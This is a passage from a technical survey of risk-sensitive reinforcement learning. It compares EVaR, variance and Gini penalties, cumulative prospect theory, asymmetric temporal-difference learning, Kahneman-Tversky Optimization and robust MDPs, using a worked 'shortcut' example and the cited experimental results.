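$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\Big\{\rho_\beta(Z) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\alpha\Big\}.$$

The EVaR formula comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds tail probabilities by expected exponentials. EVaR is also the lowest mean return over all distributions within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the original. It is coherent, equals the mean at $\alpha = 1$, and never exceeds CVaR at the same level. EVaR does not have the tower property, but Hau and colleagues showed that an agent can still optimise it by solving the entropic problem for a range of $\beta$ and keeping the best result.

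EVaR can be a very poor approximation to VaR and CVaR when disasters are rare, although *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) describes it as a good one. Marthe and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation works better when tails are light. At the 5% level, the shortcut's EVaR is about −529, whereas its CVaR is −10.2 and its VaR is 10. EVaR in effect raises the probability of disaster to 0.53, compared with 0.02 under CVaR. An agent that maximises EVaR rejects the shortcut at every $\alpha$ below about 0.9996. A designer who substitutes EVaR for CVaR may therefore get a far more risk-averse agent than intended.

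### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed losses are the hardest problem for exponential utility. If the probability of losing more than $z$ falls only as a power of $z$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta Z}]$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$. Every policy with such a tail has a value of minus infinity, however small its chance of a large loss, so the agent can't rank these policies. EVaR has the same problem, but CVaR is finite as long as the mean is.

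One reply is that most MDPs have bounded rewards, so discounting keeps every return finite. Another is to restrict the problem. *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Obermayer and Stannat, 2015) allows unbounded costs, but it limits how fast they can grow and requires the system to return strongly enough to ordinary states. These conditions fit a stable machine better than a market or an epidemic.

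Bounding rewards also greatly affects the result. If the designer clips the disaster's reward at −500 instead of −1000, the shortcut's value at $\beta = 0.01$ rises from −313 to −5.1. The agent's caution then depends mainly on the worst loss the designer chose to include.

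## Penalties on variance

For small $\beta$, entropic risk is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Many methods use this simpler expression as the objective itself:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Z^\pi] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z^\pi),$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the penalty weight. Harry Markowitz introduced the trade-off in 1952 for choosing investments, as *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts.

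A designer can also cap the variance and maximise the mean, or set a minimum for the mean and minimise the variance. These constrained problems can have different solutions from the penalised one. Suppose one action always returns 0, another has mean 1 and variance 1, and the designer caps the variance at 0.5. The best policy takes the second action with probability 0.29, which raises the variance to the cap. No $\lambda$ makes this mixture optimal, because the penalised score is always highest at one of the two pure actions.

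### Two tests of the objective

A fair coin flip that returns 0 or 10 has mean 5 and variance 25, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5. A guaranteed 0 scores 0, so the agent prefers it, even though the flip never returns less than 0 and returns 10 half the time.

Increasing an outcome $z$ of probability $p$ changes the score at the rate $p\,[1 - 2\lambda(z - \mathbb{E}[Z])]$, which is negative when $z$ is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this threshold is 1. The coin's winning outcome is 5 above the mean, so a slightly smaller prize would raise the agent's score.

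The second test reflects the shortcut's return distribution about its mean. The shortcut returns 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise, while its mirror image returns 7.98 with probability 0.999 and 1017.98 otherwise. Both have a mean of 8.99 and a variance of about 1,019, so any objective that depends only on the mean and variance scores them equally. At $\lambda = 0.001$ both score 7.97, and the agent prefers the safe route, worth 8, to either. Rejecting the shortcut avoids a possible disaster, but rejecting its mirror image gives up a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning about 1,000 for a return that is otherwise only 0.02 higher. The 5% CVaR does distinguish them, at −10.2 for the shortcut and 7.98 for its mirror image.

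### The total return or the single rewards

Some methods penalise the variance of the total return, while others penalise the variance of the rewards at single steps. The second approach goes back at least to *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, which penalised variability in the stream of rewards.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, explain how the two are related. Let $R$ be the reward at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely in proportion to their discount. Then

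$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A low per-step variance therefore guarantees a fairly steady total, but the bound can be very loose. A policy that earns −1 and then 8.99 on every run has no variance in its total, even though its rewards differ widely from step to step. In a maze that Luo and colleagues used, raising the fixed reward at the goal from 10 to 20 increased the per-step variance of a risk-free route from 10 to about 36.4.

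Per-step variance also does not capture correlations between rewards at different steps. Suppose one policy earns +1 or −1 by a fresh coin flip at every step, while another flips once and repeats the result forever. Both have a per-step variance of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return has a variance of 5.3 under the first policy and 100 under the second.

Whether to penalize the variance of the total return or of the reward at each step depends on what the designer cares about. An investor who will spend the money at the end of the year should consider the variance of the total. A pensioner who lives on monthly payments, or a manufacturer that sells its product by the metre, has reason to care about the variance at each step.

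### Why variance does not add up over time

Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, gave formulae for the variance and higher moments of the discounted return. For a fixed policy with reward $r(s)$ in state $s$, let $J(s)$ be the mean return from $s$ and $M(s)$ the mean of its square. Squaring $Z = r + \gamma Z'$ and averaging gives

$$M(s) = r(s)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s)J(s') + \gamma^2\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s)M(s').$$

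Once $J$ is known, this equation is linear in $M$, and the variance is $M(s) - J(s)^2$. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extended the recursion to undiscounted episodic tasks and used its linearity to estimate both moments from samples.

The variance has a recursion of its own, which follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \gamma^2\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(J(s')\big) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s)\,\mathrm{Var}(s')\Big].$$

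The first term measures how far apart the mean returns of the possible next states are, and the second averages the variance that remains after the next step. The first term makes it harder for the agent to choose a policy, because raising the mean return after a lucky step moves those means further apart, which can lower the score at the start.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. With the stakes raised to 10, the agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and can then take or decline a sure 10. If it always takes the sure 10, the total has mean 15 and variance 25, for a score of 2.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$. If it takes the sure 10 only after receiving 0, the total is always 10 and the score is 10, so the best plan is to decline free reward after a lucky start. Under this plan, each step's reward has variance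 25, but their covariance is −25, so the total has zero variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that such an agent may even seek out losses.

Ordinary dynamic programming can't find this plan because it would always take the second 10. The plan also requires the agent to remember what it has earned, because the state alone doesn't show whether the first step was lucky.

### How hard the problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that, over a finite horizon, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean with at most a given variance, so no algorithm can always solve the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

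Their proof encodes the partition problem in an MDP. With probability ½ the run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states, and in state $i$ it chooses to gain or lose a fixed amount $r_i$. Maximising the mean is easy, because the agent can choose the gain in every state. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses always cancel, so a zero-variance policy exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Such a split is easy to find for 3, 5 and 8, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the general problem.

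The hardness result depends partly on the numbers being large. If rewards are integers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can approximate the best trade-off in time polynomial in the size of the largest reward. They add the reward collected so far to the state and work with the mean and the second moment, which, unlike the variance, are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. Linear programming then finds the attainable pairs of mean and second moment. The method doesn't extend to policies that use only the time and the current state, for which the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small.

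### A variance-penalised policy gradient

Most learning algorithms settle for a good policy instead of the best one, and improve it by gradient steps. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and let $\omega = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for one run. This vector is the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. The gradient of the mean return $J$ is $\mathbb{E}[Z\omega]$, so an ordinary agent follows $\omega$ more strongly after runs with high returns. The gradient of the variance is

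$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}[Z^2\omega] - 2J\,\mathbb{E}[Z\omega].$$

A single batch of runs gives unbiased estimates of $\mathbb{E}[Z^2\omega]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z\omega]$, but multiplying estimates of $J$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z\omega]$ from the same runs gives a biased estimate of their product. With only one run, the estimate of the product is $Z^2\omega$, so the estimate of the variance gradient becomes $Z^2\omega - 2Z^2\omega = -Z^2\omega$. An agent that steps against this estimate to reduce variance instead raises the second moment of its return.

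The direct remedy is double sampling, which estimates $J$ from one set of runs and $\mathbb{E}[Z\omega]$ from another. Luo and colleagues simply split each batch in half. They also describe three methods that avoid double sampling:

- A method from 2012 by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor works on two timescales. It updates running estimates of the mean and variance quickly and the policy slowly, so that the estimates stay nearly correct for the current policy.
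- A method from 2013 by Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh estimates the gradients by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters and measuring how the mean and the second moment respond. To enforce a cap on the variance, it also treats $\lambda$ as a dual variable, which rises while the variance is above the cap and falls otherwise.
- The identity $J^2 = \max_y(2yJ - y^2)$ removes the product. For a fixed $y$, the agent only has to maximise the mean of $Z - \lambda Z^2 + 2\lambda yZ$, which one set of runs can estimate. It then resets $y$ to the new mean and repeats.

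All three still contain the squared return, which makes the gradient noisy and sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Shrinking the rewards to compensate also changes the trade-off between mean and variance, because multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$.

The identity with $y$ is especially convenient for per-step variance, where $y$ is the mean reward per step. It turns each reward $r$ into $r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda yr$, which any ordinary algorithm can maximize. But this can turn a good reward into a bad one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a goal reward of 20 becomes $-20 + 4y$. Early in training, $y$ is often negative, so the agent learns to avoid the goal.

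### Semivariance, Gini deviation and other measures of spread

Semivariance counts only returns below the mean: $\mathbb{E}[(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])^2\,\mathbf{1}_{Z \le \mathbb{E}[Z]}]$. It is about 1,018 for the shortcut and 1.02 for its mirror image, so it passes the second test. It still fails the first, because the coin flip has a semivariance of 12.5 and scores −1.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Using the square root, called the semideviation, fixes this failure for weights up to 1.

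Luo and colleagues proposed Gini deviation, half the average distance between two independent draws of the return:

$$\mathrm{GD}(Z) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|Z_1 - Z_2| = \int_0^1 (2u-1)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

Gini deviation is half the expected distance between two independent draws of the return. Replacing the distance with its square would give the variance. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies the Gini deviation by the same constant. Gini deviation can also be written as an integral over the quantiles of the return, which lets an algorithm estimate its gradient by sorting a batch of returns.

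The following table compares these measures and adds CVaR deviation (the mean minus the 5% CVaR). The last column gives the penalty weights at which a better gamble never gets a lower score.

| Measure of spread | Shortcut | Mirror image | Safe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1,019 | 1,019 | none |
| Standard deviation | 31.9 | 31.9 | none |
| Semivariance | 1,018 | 1.02 | none |
| Semideviation | 31.9 | 1.01 | up to 1 |
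| Gini deviation | 1.01 | 1.01 | up to 1 |
| CVaR deviation | 19.2 | 1.01 | up to 1 |

Gini deviation is symmetric, so it too penalizes a lottery win as much as a disaster of the same size and probability. It also guards only weakly against rare events. The mean minus $\lambda$ times Gini deviation is a spectral risk measure with weights $1 + \lambda - 2\lambda u$, which never exceed 2 when $\lambda \le 1$. The agent acts as if a rare disaster were at most twice as likely as it is, compared with twenty times under 5% CVaR. The agent rejects the shortcut only if $\lambda$ is above 0.98, and if the disaster returned −500, it would accept the shortcut for every $\lambda \le 1$.

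The experiments mostly tested whether agents learn to avoid noise. In the 2023 maze, every move had a reward of −1 except entering one cell on the shortest path, where the reward was −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With a goal reward of 20, the split-batch variance method learned the detour well. Raising the goal reward to 40 left the risk unchanged, but every method based on total variance got worse and the per-step method failed. In a simulated moon landing with a noisy right half, the variance methods didn't learn to land reliably. The Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed more often on the left. The per-step method did better in robot simulations with noise in only one region.

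*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures and replaced the biased 2023 gradient estimate for Gini deviation. Variance and semivariance again gave unstable updates. CVaR deviation and Gini deviation were the most reliable, followed closely by semideviation and mean absolute deviation. In the moon-landing task, agents using any of these four landed on the quiet side more than 80% of the time. Standard deviation worked well only when the noise was roughly Gaussian.

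These results are good evidence that squared returns are hard to learn from. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because nearly all the added noise was symmetric, and symmetric noise can't be used to test whether a measure distinguishes gains from losses. Based on the table, semideviation and CVaR deviation are better choices for tail risk than Gini deviation.

### Using the spread of value estimates

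An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside an estimate of its value, the critic. Variance-penalised versions usually add a second critic that learns the variance. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, replaced this second critic with two statistical methods for putting confidence intervals around learned values. Random scaling measures how much the value estimates have fluctuated around their running average. The bootstrap keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the transitions, and measures how much the copies differ. The agent subtracts a multiple of either quantity, up to a cap, from the value of each action.

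On a grid with a noisy central zone, random scaling cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to 500 with little change in the mean. Panda and colleagues then simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements and a noise model they specified. The random-scaling agent reduced the standard deviation of the wire's critical current (the most it can carry without resistance) from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, but also lowered the mean critical current by 6.3%.

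Panda and colleagues' convergence proofs require only that the penalty be bounded, not that it accurately estimate the return's variance. This makes the proofs easier but weakens their guarantees, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may not match those for the true variance. Disagreement between copies partly measures how little the agent has learned. If the step sizes shrink as the proof requires, the copies should eventually agree even where returns remain variable.

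The wire results also show that a setting with lower variance can have worse tail risk. The setting with the steadiest returns had a standard deviation of 2.52 and averaged 52.55 over its worst tenth of runs. A designer worried about bad runs should have preferred a penalty weight a hundred times larger, which gave a standard deviation of 4.16 but averaged 53.43 over its worst tenth and had a higher overall mean.

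### Where variance remains a sensible choice

Penalising variance makes sense when deviations in both directions do harm. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants a thick layer but also wants the components to be alike. An unusually thick layer is then a defect, so it is correct to penalise it.

A variance penalty works when returns are close to Gaussian, because the mean and variance determine a Gaussian distribution. For example, the 5% CVaR of a Gaussian return is its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. A portfolio of many small, weakly related positions may have nearly Gaussian returns, though returns that look Gaussian in ordinary times can still have a heavy lower tail.

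For other problems, a designer can check whether any plausible return lies more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. If none does, the agent won't reject a gamble because its possible gains are too large. But a variance penalty penalizes a rare loss no more than an equally rare gain of the same size, so it suits small fluctuations better than disasters.

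## Prospect theory and human attitudes to risk

Unlike a variance penalty, people treat gains and losses differently. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out cumulative prospect theory, a mathematical model of how people choose between gambles. The model is descriptive, not normative, but some researchers have used it as an objective for artificial agents, arguing that a system built for people should value outcomes as people do.

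### Cumulative prospect theory

In the theory, a person judges each outcome against a reference point, such as current wealth or the usual length of a journey. Let $z$ be the return minus the reference point, so that a positive $z$ is a gain and a negative $z$ a loss. With the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the value function is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -2.25\,(-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < 0.\end{cases}$$

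The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss matter a little less. The factor 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is known as loss aversion.

People also behave as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and moderate and large ones smaller. The weighting function is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\eta}{\big(p^\eta + (1-p)^\eta\big)^{1/\eta}},$$

with $\eta = 0.61$ for gains and 0.69 for losses. Like a distortion risk measure, it acts on cumulative probabilities, but the theory counts losses from the worst upward and gains from the best downward. The decision weight of a loss is $w$ of the probability of doing at least that badly, minus $w$ of the probability of doing strictly worse. A gamble's score is the sum of its values times their decision weights.

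The original theory of 1979 weighted each outcome's probability separately, which can make a gamble look better than its best prize, a fault that cumulative weights remove. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, recall an example with twenty equally likely outcomes from −10 to 180. The weighting function for gains turns each probability of 0.05 into about 0.13. Even without curvature in the value function, the weighted sum is about 224, which is more than the gamble's highest payoff of 180.

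For the shortcut, with the reference point at 0, the disaster's probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.0084, and the ordinary trip's 0.999 gets about 0.977. The score is

$$0.9766 \times 10^{0.88} - 0.00842 \times 2.25 \times 1000^{0.88} \approx -0.9.$$

The safe route scores $8^{0.88} \approx 6.2$, so the agent rejects the shortcut. It does so because of the probability weighting, not loss aversion. With the same value function but the true probabilities, the shortcut would score 6.6 and the agent would take it. Keeping the weighting function but removing loss aversion would give the shortcut a score of 3.7, still below the safe route's.

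The same agent is cautious about only some gambles. The table lists four gambles, each of which returns either the stated amount or 0, along with the sure return that the agent values as much as each gamble.

| Gamble | Mean | Equally valued sure return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of winning 1000 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 50% chance of winning 10 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 50% chance of losing 10 | −5 | −4.1 |
| 0.1% chance of losing 1000 | −1 | −4.4 |

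The agent shows what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. It buys lottery tickets and insurance, avoids risk when gains are likely, and gambles to escape likely losses. It would even choose a 60% chance of losing 10 over a sure loss of 5, though the gamble loses 6 on average. An agent that maximises CVaR or a mixture of CVaRs would always take the sure loss, because neither measure can exceed the mean.

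The choice also depends on the reference point. Suppose the agent can take a sure 5 or flip a coin for 0 or 10. It takes the sure 5 if its reference point is 0, but if its reference point is 10, both options involve losses and it flips the coin. Raising the reference point by 10 is the same as subtracting 10 from every return, and this changes the agent's choice, so the score isn't cash-invariant. In 2015, Shen and colleagues dropped convexity from their definition of a risk measure because people are not always risk-averse, but they kept cash invariance, so their wider class still excludes this score.

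### Optimising the score

Prashanth and colleagues trained agents to maximize the prospect-theory score directly. To estimate a policy's score, they ran the policy many times, sorted the returns and applied the decision weights to the sorted list. In a thousand runs, the worst loss gets a weight of 0.0084 and the second worst 0.0051, whereas an ordinary average would give each 0.001.

The estimate converges slowly because the fitted weighting functions are infinitely steep at zero. If their slopes were bounded, the number of runs needed for an error of $\epsilon$ would grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. For the fitted functions, the number of runs that guarantees this error grows as $1/\epsilon^{2/0.61}$, so halving the guaranteed error requires nearly ten times as many runs, rather than four times as many.

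The score has no Bellman equation, and the best policy may need to choose actions at random. Prashanth and colleagues therefore estimate gradients by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters, as in the 2013 method for variance penalties. At each step, they compare the score at two opposite perturbations, which takes two evaluations however many parameters the policy has. Because the score estimate is biased in finite samples, the number of runs per evaluation has to grow as training proceeds. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied policy-gradient methods to the same objective.

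Their experiment used simulated traffic lights. The reference point was the delay under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay counted as a gain. One agent maximised the full prospect-theory score, a second used the value function with true probabilities, and a third minimised the average delay. Each trained for 200 iterations and then ran in 100 test simulations. The first agent had the highest prospect-theory score and the third had the lowest. This is expected, because only the first agent was optimising the score used in the test. The result shows that the optimiser works, but the experiment did not measure which lights drivers prefer.

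### Learning more from bad surprises

A second approach changes how the agent learns from the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which is the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed multiplying positive errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. When $\kappa$ is positive, a disappointment lowers the estimate by more than an equally large pleasant surprise raises it.

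For a single gamble, the estimate converges to the value at which the weighted positive and negative errors balance, which is an expectile. At $\kappa = 0.9$, negative errors count nineteen times as much as positive ones, and the shortcut's value is −8.9, as found earlier for that expectile. The agent rejects the shortcut once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.33, when negative errors count roughly twice as much as positive ones. Over several steps, the rule applies the expectile at every step, which is different from taking the expectile of the total return.

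Shen, Tobia and colleagues replaced the two multipliers with a general increasing function $u(\delta)$ in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They proved that the estimates converge if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold and the slope of $u$ stays between two positive bounds. A curved $u$ also distorts probabilities, so the agent needs no separate weighting function.

Shen and colleagues show that if $u$ has the shape of the prospect-theory value function, flattening out for large surprises in both directions, the agent underestimates small probabilities and overestimates large ones. They liken this to prospect theory's treatment of losses, but Tversky and Kahneman's function overweights small probabilities of losses as well as gains. With one of their example curves, in which $u$ grows as the square root of the surprise and losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, the agent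 values the shortcut at 9.998 and takes it, almost ignoring the disaster. A curve that steepens for large surprises has the opposite effect.

### Evidence from human learners

Shen and colleagues fitted these models to the choices of 30 healthy young adults who played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three linked decisions per round. The riskiest path earned the most on average, and the most cautious one lost money. Seventeen players mainly took the riskiest path, six mainly took the most cautious one, and seven had no clear preference. The model with curved responses to surprise fitted the choices much better than both ordinary Q-learning and a model that applied a utility function to the rewards. For most players, the fitted curve flattened in both directions, the same general shape that leads an agent to neglect rare disasters. The game did not test one-in-a-thousand losses, so extending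 the fitted curves to them is speculative.

*Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) reports a simpler test in a brain scanner. Sixteen people learned by experience that one slot machine always paid 20 cents and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Most preferred the sure 20 cents. For 15 of the 16 people, a model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises explained the choices better than one with a curved utility for money.

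Ordinary learning can also produce apparent risk aversion. After a run of bad luck, a learner stops choosing the risky machine and never discovers that it has underestimated the machine's value. To separate this effect from real differences in value, Niv and colleagues included trials with only one machine. They used activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward surprises, to infer the value each person placed on that machine. The inferred advantage of the sure machine was larger in people who chose it more often, with a correlation of 0.60. The researchers found no sign of curved utility for the sure payments, but curvature would be hard to detect with amounts this small.

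Other experiments complicate this account. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) found a signal in the anterior insula for errors in predicting risk itself, in a study of 41 people. The brain may therefore track risk separately as well as including it in learned values. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, 2021) linked positive surprises to more risk-seeking and negative ones to more risk aversion, so a person's attitude to risk may change with recent luck. Choices about an even chance of 0 or 40 cents measure aversion to variance but reveal little about attitudes to rare disasters.

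### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory has also given its name to a training method for language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from responses that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, it compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

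$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ for undesirable ones. Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the earlier version.

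The method keeps prospect theory's reference point and a value function that is concave for gains and convex for losses. It replaces the power function with the logistic function for numerical stability, and it drops probability weighting because people never see a language model's full distribution of responses. By default it also drops loss aversion, giving desirable and undesirable responses the same weight of 1. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as undesirable ones, though they suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic output.

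In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of responses ranked by preference. On a set of mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Removing KTO's reference point lowered the score to 49.5%, and replacing its S-shaped value function with a linear one lowered it to 42.0%. Counting undesirable responses double, as a loss-averse person might, also lowered the score, to 47.0%.

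*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapted it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* cites the method's need for only single labels and its tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad examples, which are practical advantages that have little to do with attitudes to risk.

The method doesn't make a model averse to rare disasters, and the S-shape may even work against this. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence on training vanishes as its $r - z_0$ becomes extreme. This protects against wrong labels, but training also hardly corrects an undesirable response that the model has come to favour very strongly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $r$ is about 1/5,500 as large for an undesirable response with $r$ 100 above the reference point as for one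 at the reference point.

### Should agents copy human attitudes?

Prashanth and colleagues argue that a system serving people should match their preferences, and that no expected-utility objective can do this. Their example, adapted from Maurice Allais, concerns traffic policies. People usually prefer a certain throughput of 1,000 vehicles to a policy that gives 10,000 with probability 0.1, 1,000 with probability 0.89 and 100 with probability 0.01. If a 0.89 chance of 1,000 becomes a 0.89 chance of 100 under both policies, most people switch to the second policy. The change alters both expected utilities by the same amount, so no utility function can produce the switch. Expertise doesn't remove the pattern, since Tversky and Kahneman found an equivalent one in 53% of 156 money managers.

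That makes the fourfold pattern common, but not sensible. Shen and colleagues call risk-seeking economically irrational, and an agent that follows the pattern loses money. If it judges each offer separately, it would pay up to 8.1 for a lottery ticket worth 1 on average, and up to 4.4 to remove a risk that costs 1 on average. A trader who supplied both at those prices would gain about 10.5 per round on average. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that inflating small probabilities guards against errors in the model, but it also inflates the probabilities of lucky events. In their example, one stock gains 10,000 with probability 0.001, and another is certain to gain 11. The agent buys the first, even though it is worth less on average, and its choice would be even worse if the model had overstated the chance of the gain.

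People also vary in their attitudes to risk, so there is no single human attitude to copy. The published prospect theory parameters are medians, and the participants in Niv and colleagues' experiment had widely different risk preferences, which changed between sessions.

The case for copying human risk attitudes is strongest for the value function. If drivers mind ten extra minutes more than they enjoy ten saved, a traffic controller that ignores this serves them badly. Probability weighting is harder to defend, because delays will occur at their true frequency regardless of what drivers believe. The prospect-theory agent refuses the shortcut only because of this weighting, so an agent that used the human value function with the true probabilities would take it.

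Probability weighting is also least reliable for the rarest events. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. A person who neglects the disaster takes the shortcut too. CVaR is a more dependable way to make an agent overweight rare disasters, and it doesn't also make the agent overweight rare large gains.

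## Risk aversion as caution about a wrong model

An agent that maximises CVaR acts as if rare disasters were more likely than its model implies. If the model is right, the agent is distorting the odds to be cautious. But the same behaviour can be a sensible precaution when the model may be wrong, since the true chance of disaster may exceed the estimate. Both interpretations give the same number for a coherent risk measure, because the measure equals the worst mean return over a set of alternative probability distributions.

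### The dual representation

Suppose a gamble has finitely many outcomes $\omega$ with probabilities $P(\omega)$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states the result in terms of rewards. For each coherent measure $\rho$ there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, known as the risk envelope, such that

$$\rho(Z) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z].$$

This follows from the axioms. A superadditive and homogeneous measure is concave, so it is the minimum of the linear functions, possibly with constant terms, that touch it from above. Homogeneity removes the constant terms, leaving weighted sums of the returns. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative and cash invariance makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

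For the mean, the envelope contains only $P$. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{Q : Q(\omega) \le P(\omega)/\alpha \text{ for every } \omega\}.$$

At the 5% level the cap is 20, so the worst distribution raises the shortcut's probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.02, which gives the same value as before, −10.2.

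Convex measures that are not homogeneous keep the constant terms, which act as a penalty on each alternative distribution. For entropic risk the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ departs from $P$:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_\omega Q(\omega)\log\frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}.$$

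The minimising distribution multiplies each probability by $e^{-\beta Z(\omega)}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.001$, it gives the shortcut's disaster a probability of 0.0027. The mean return is then 7.23 and the penalty 1.02, which add up to the 8.26 found earlier, up to rounding. At $\beta = 0.01$, the probability of disaster rises to 0.96. Entropic risk has no cap like CVaR's, so a large enough loss can dominate the calculation however rare it is.

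### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP applies the same idea to the transition probabilities. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case mean return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[Z].$$

We can picture this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chooses the model under which that policy performs worst.

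The problem becomes tractable if nature can choose separately for each state and action, so that the set $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (Achab and Neu, 2021) calls this property $(s,a)$-rectangularity.

To derive the Bellman equation, fix the agent's policy. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Nature can therefore solve its problem by looking one step ahead. Adding the agent's own choice of action gives the robust Bellman equation:

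$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge as they do in an ordinary MDP.

A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately at each state but allows links between the actions there. In an example from Grand-Clément, two actions lead to either a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. The first reaches the good state with an unknown probability $p$, and the second with probability $1-p$. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. If the designer instead lets nature choose separately for each action, both actions can lead to the bad state, and the worst-case value falls from ½ to 0.

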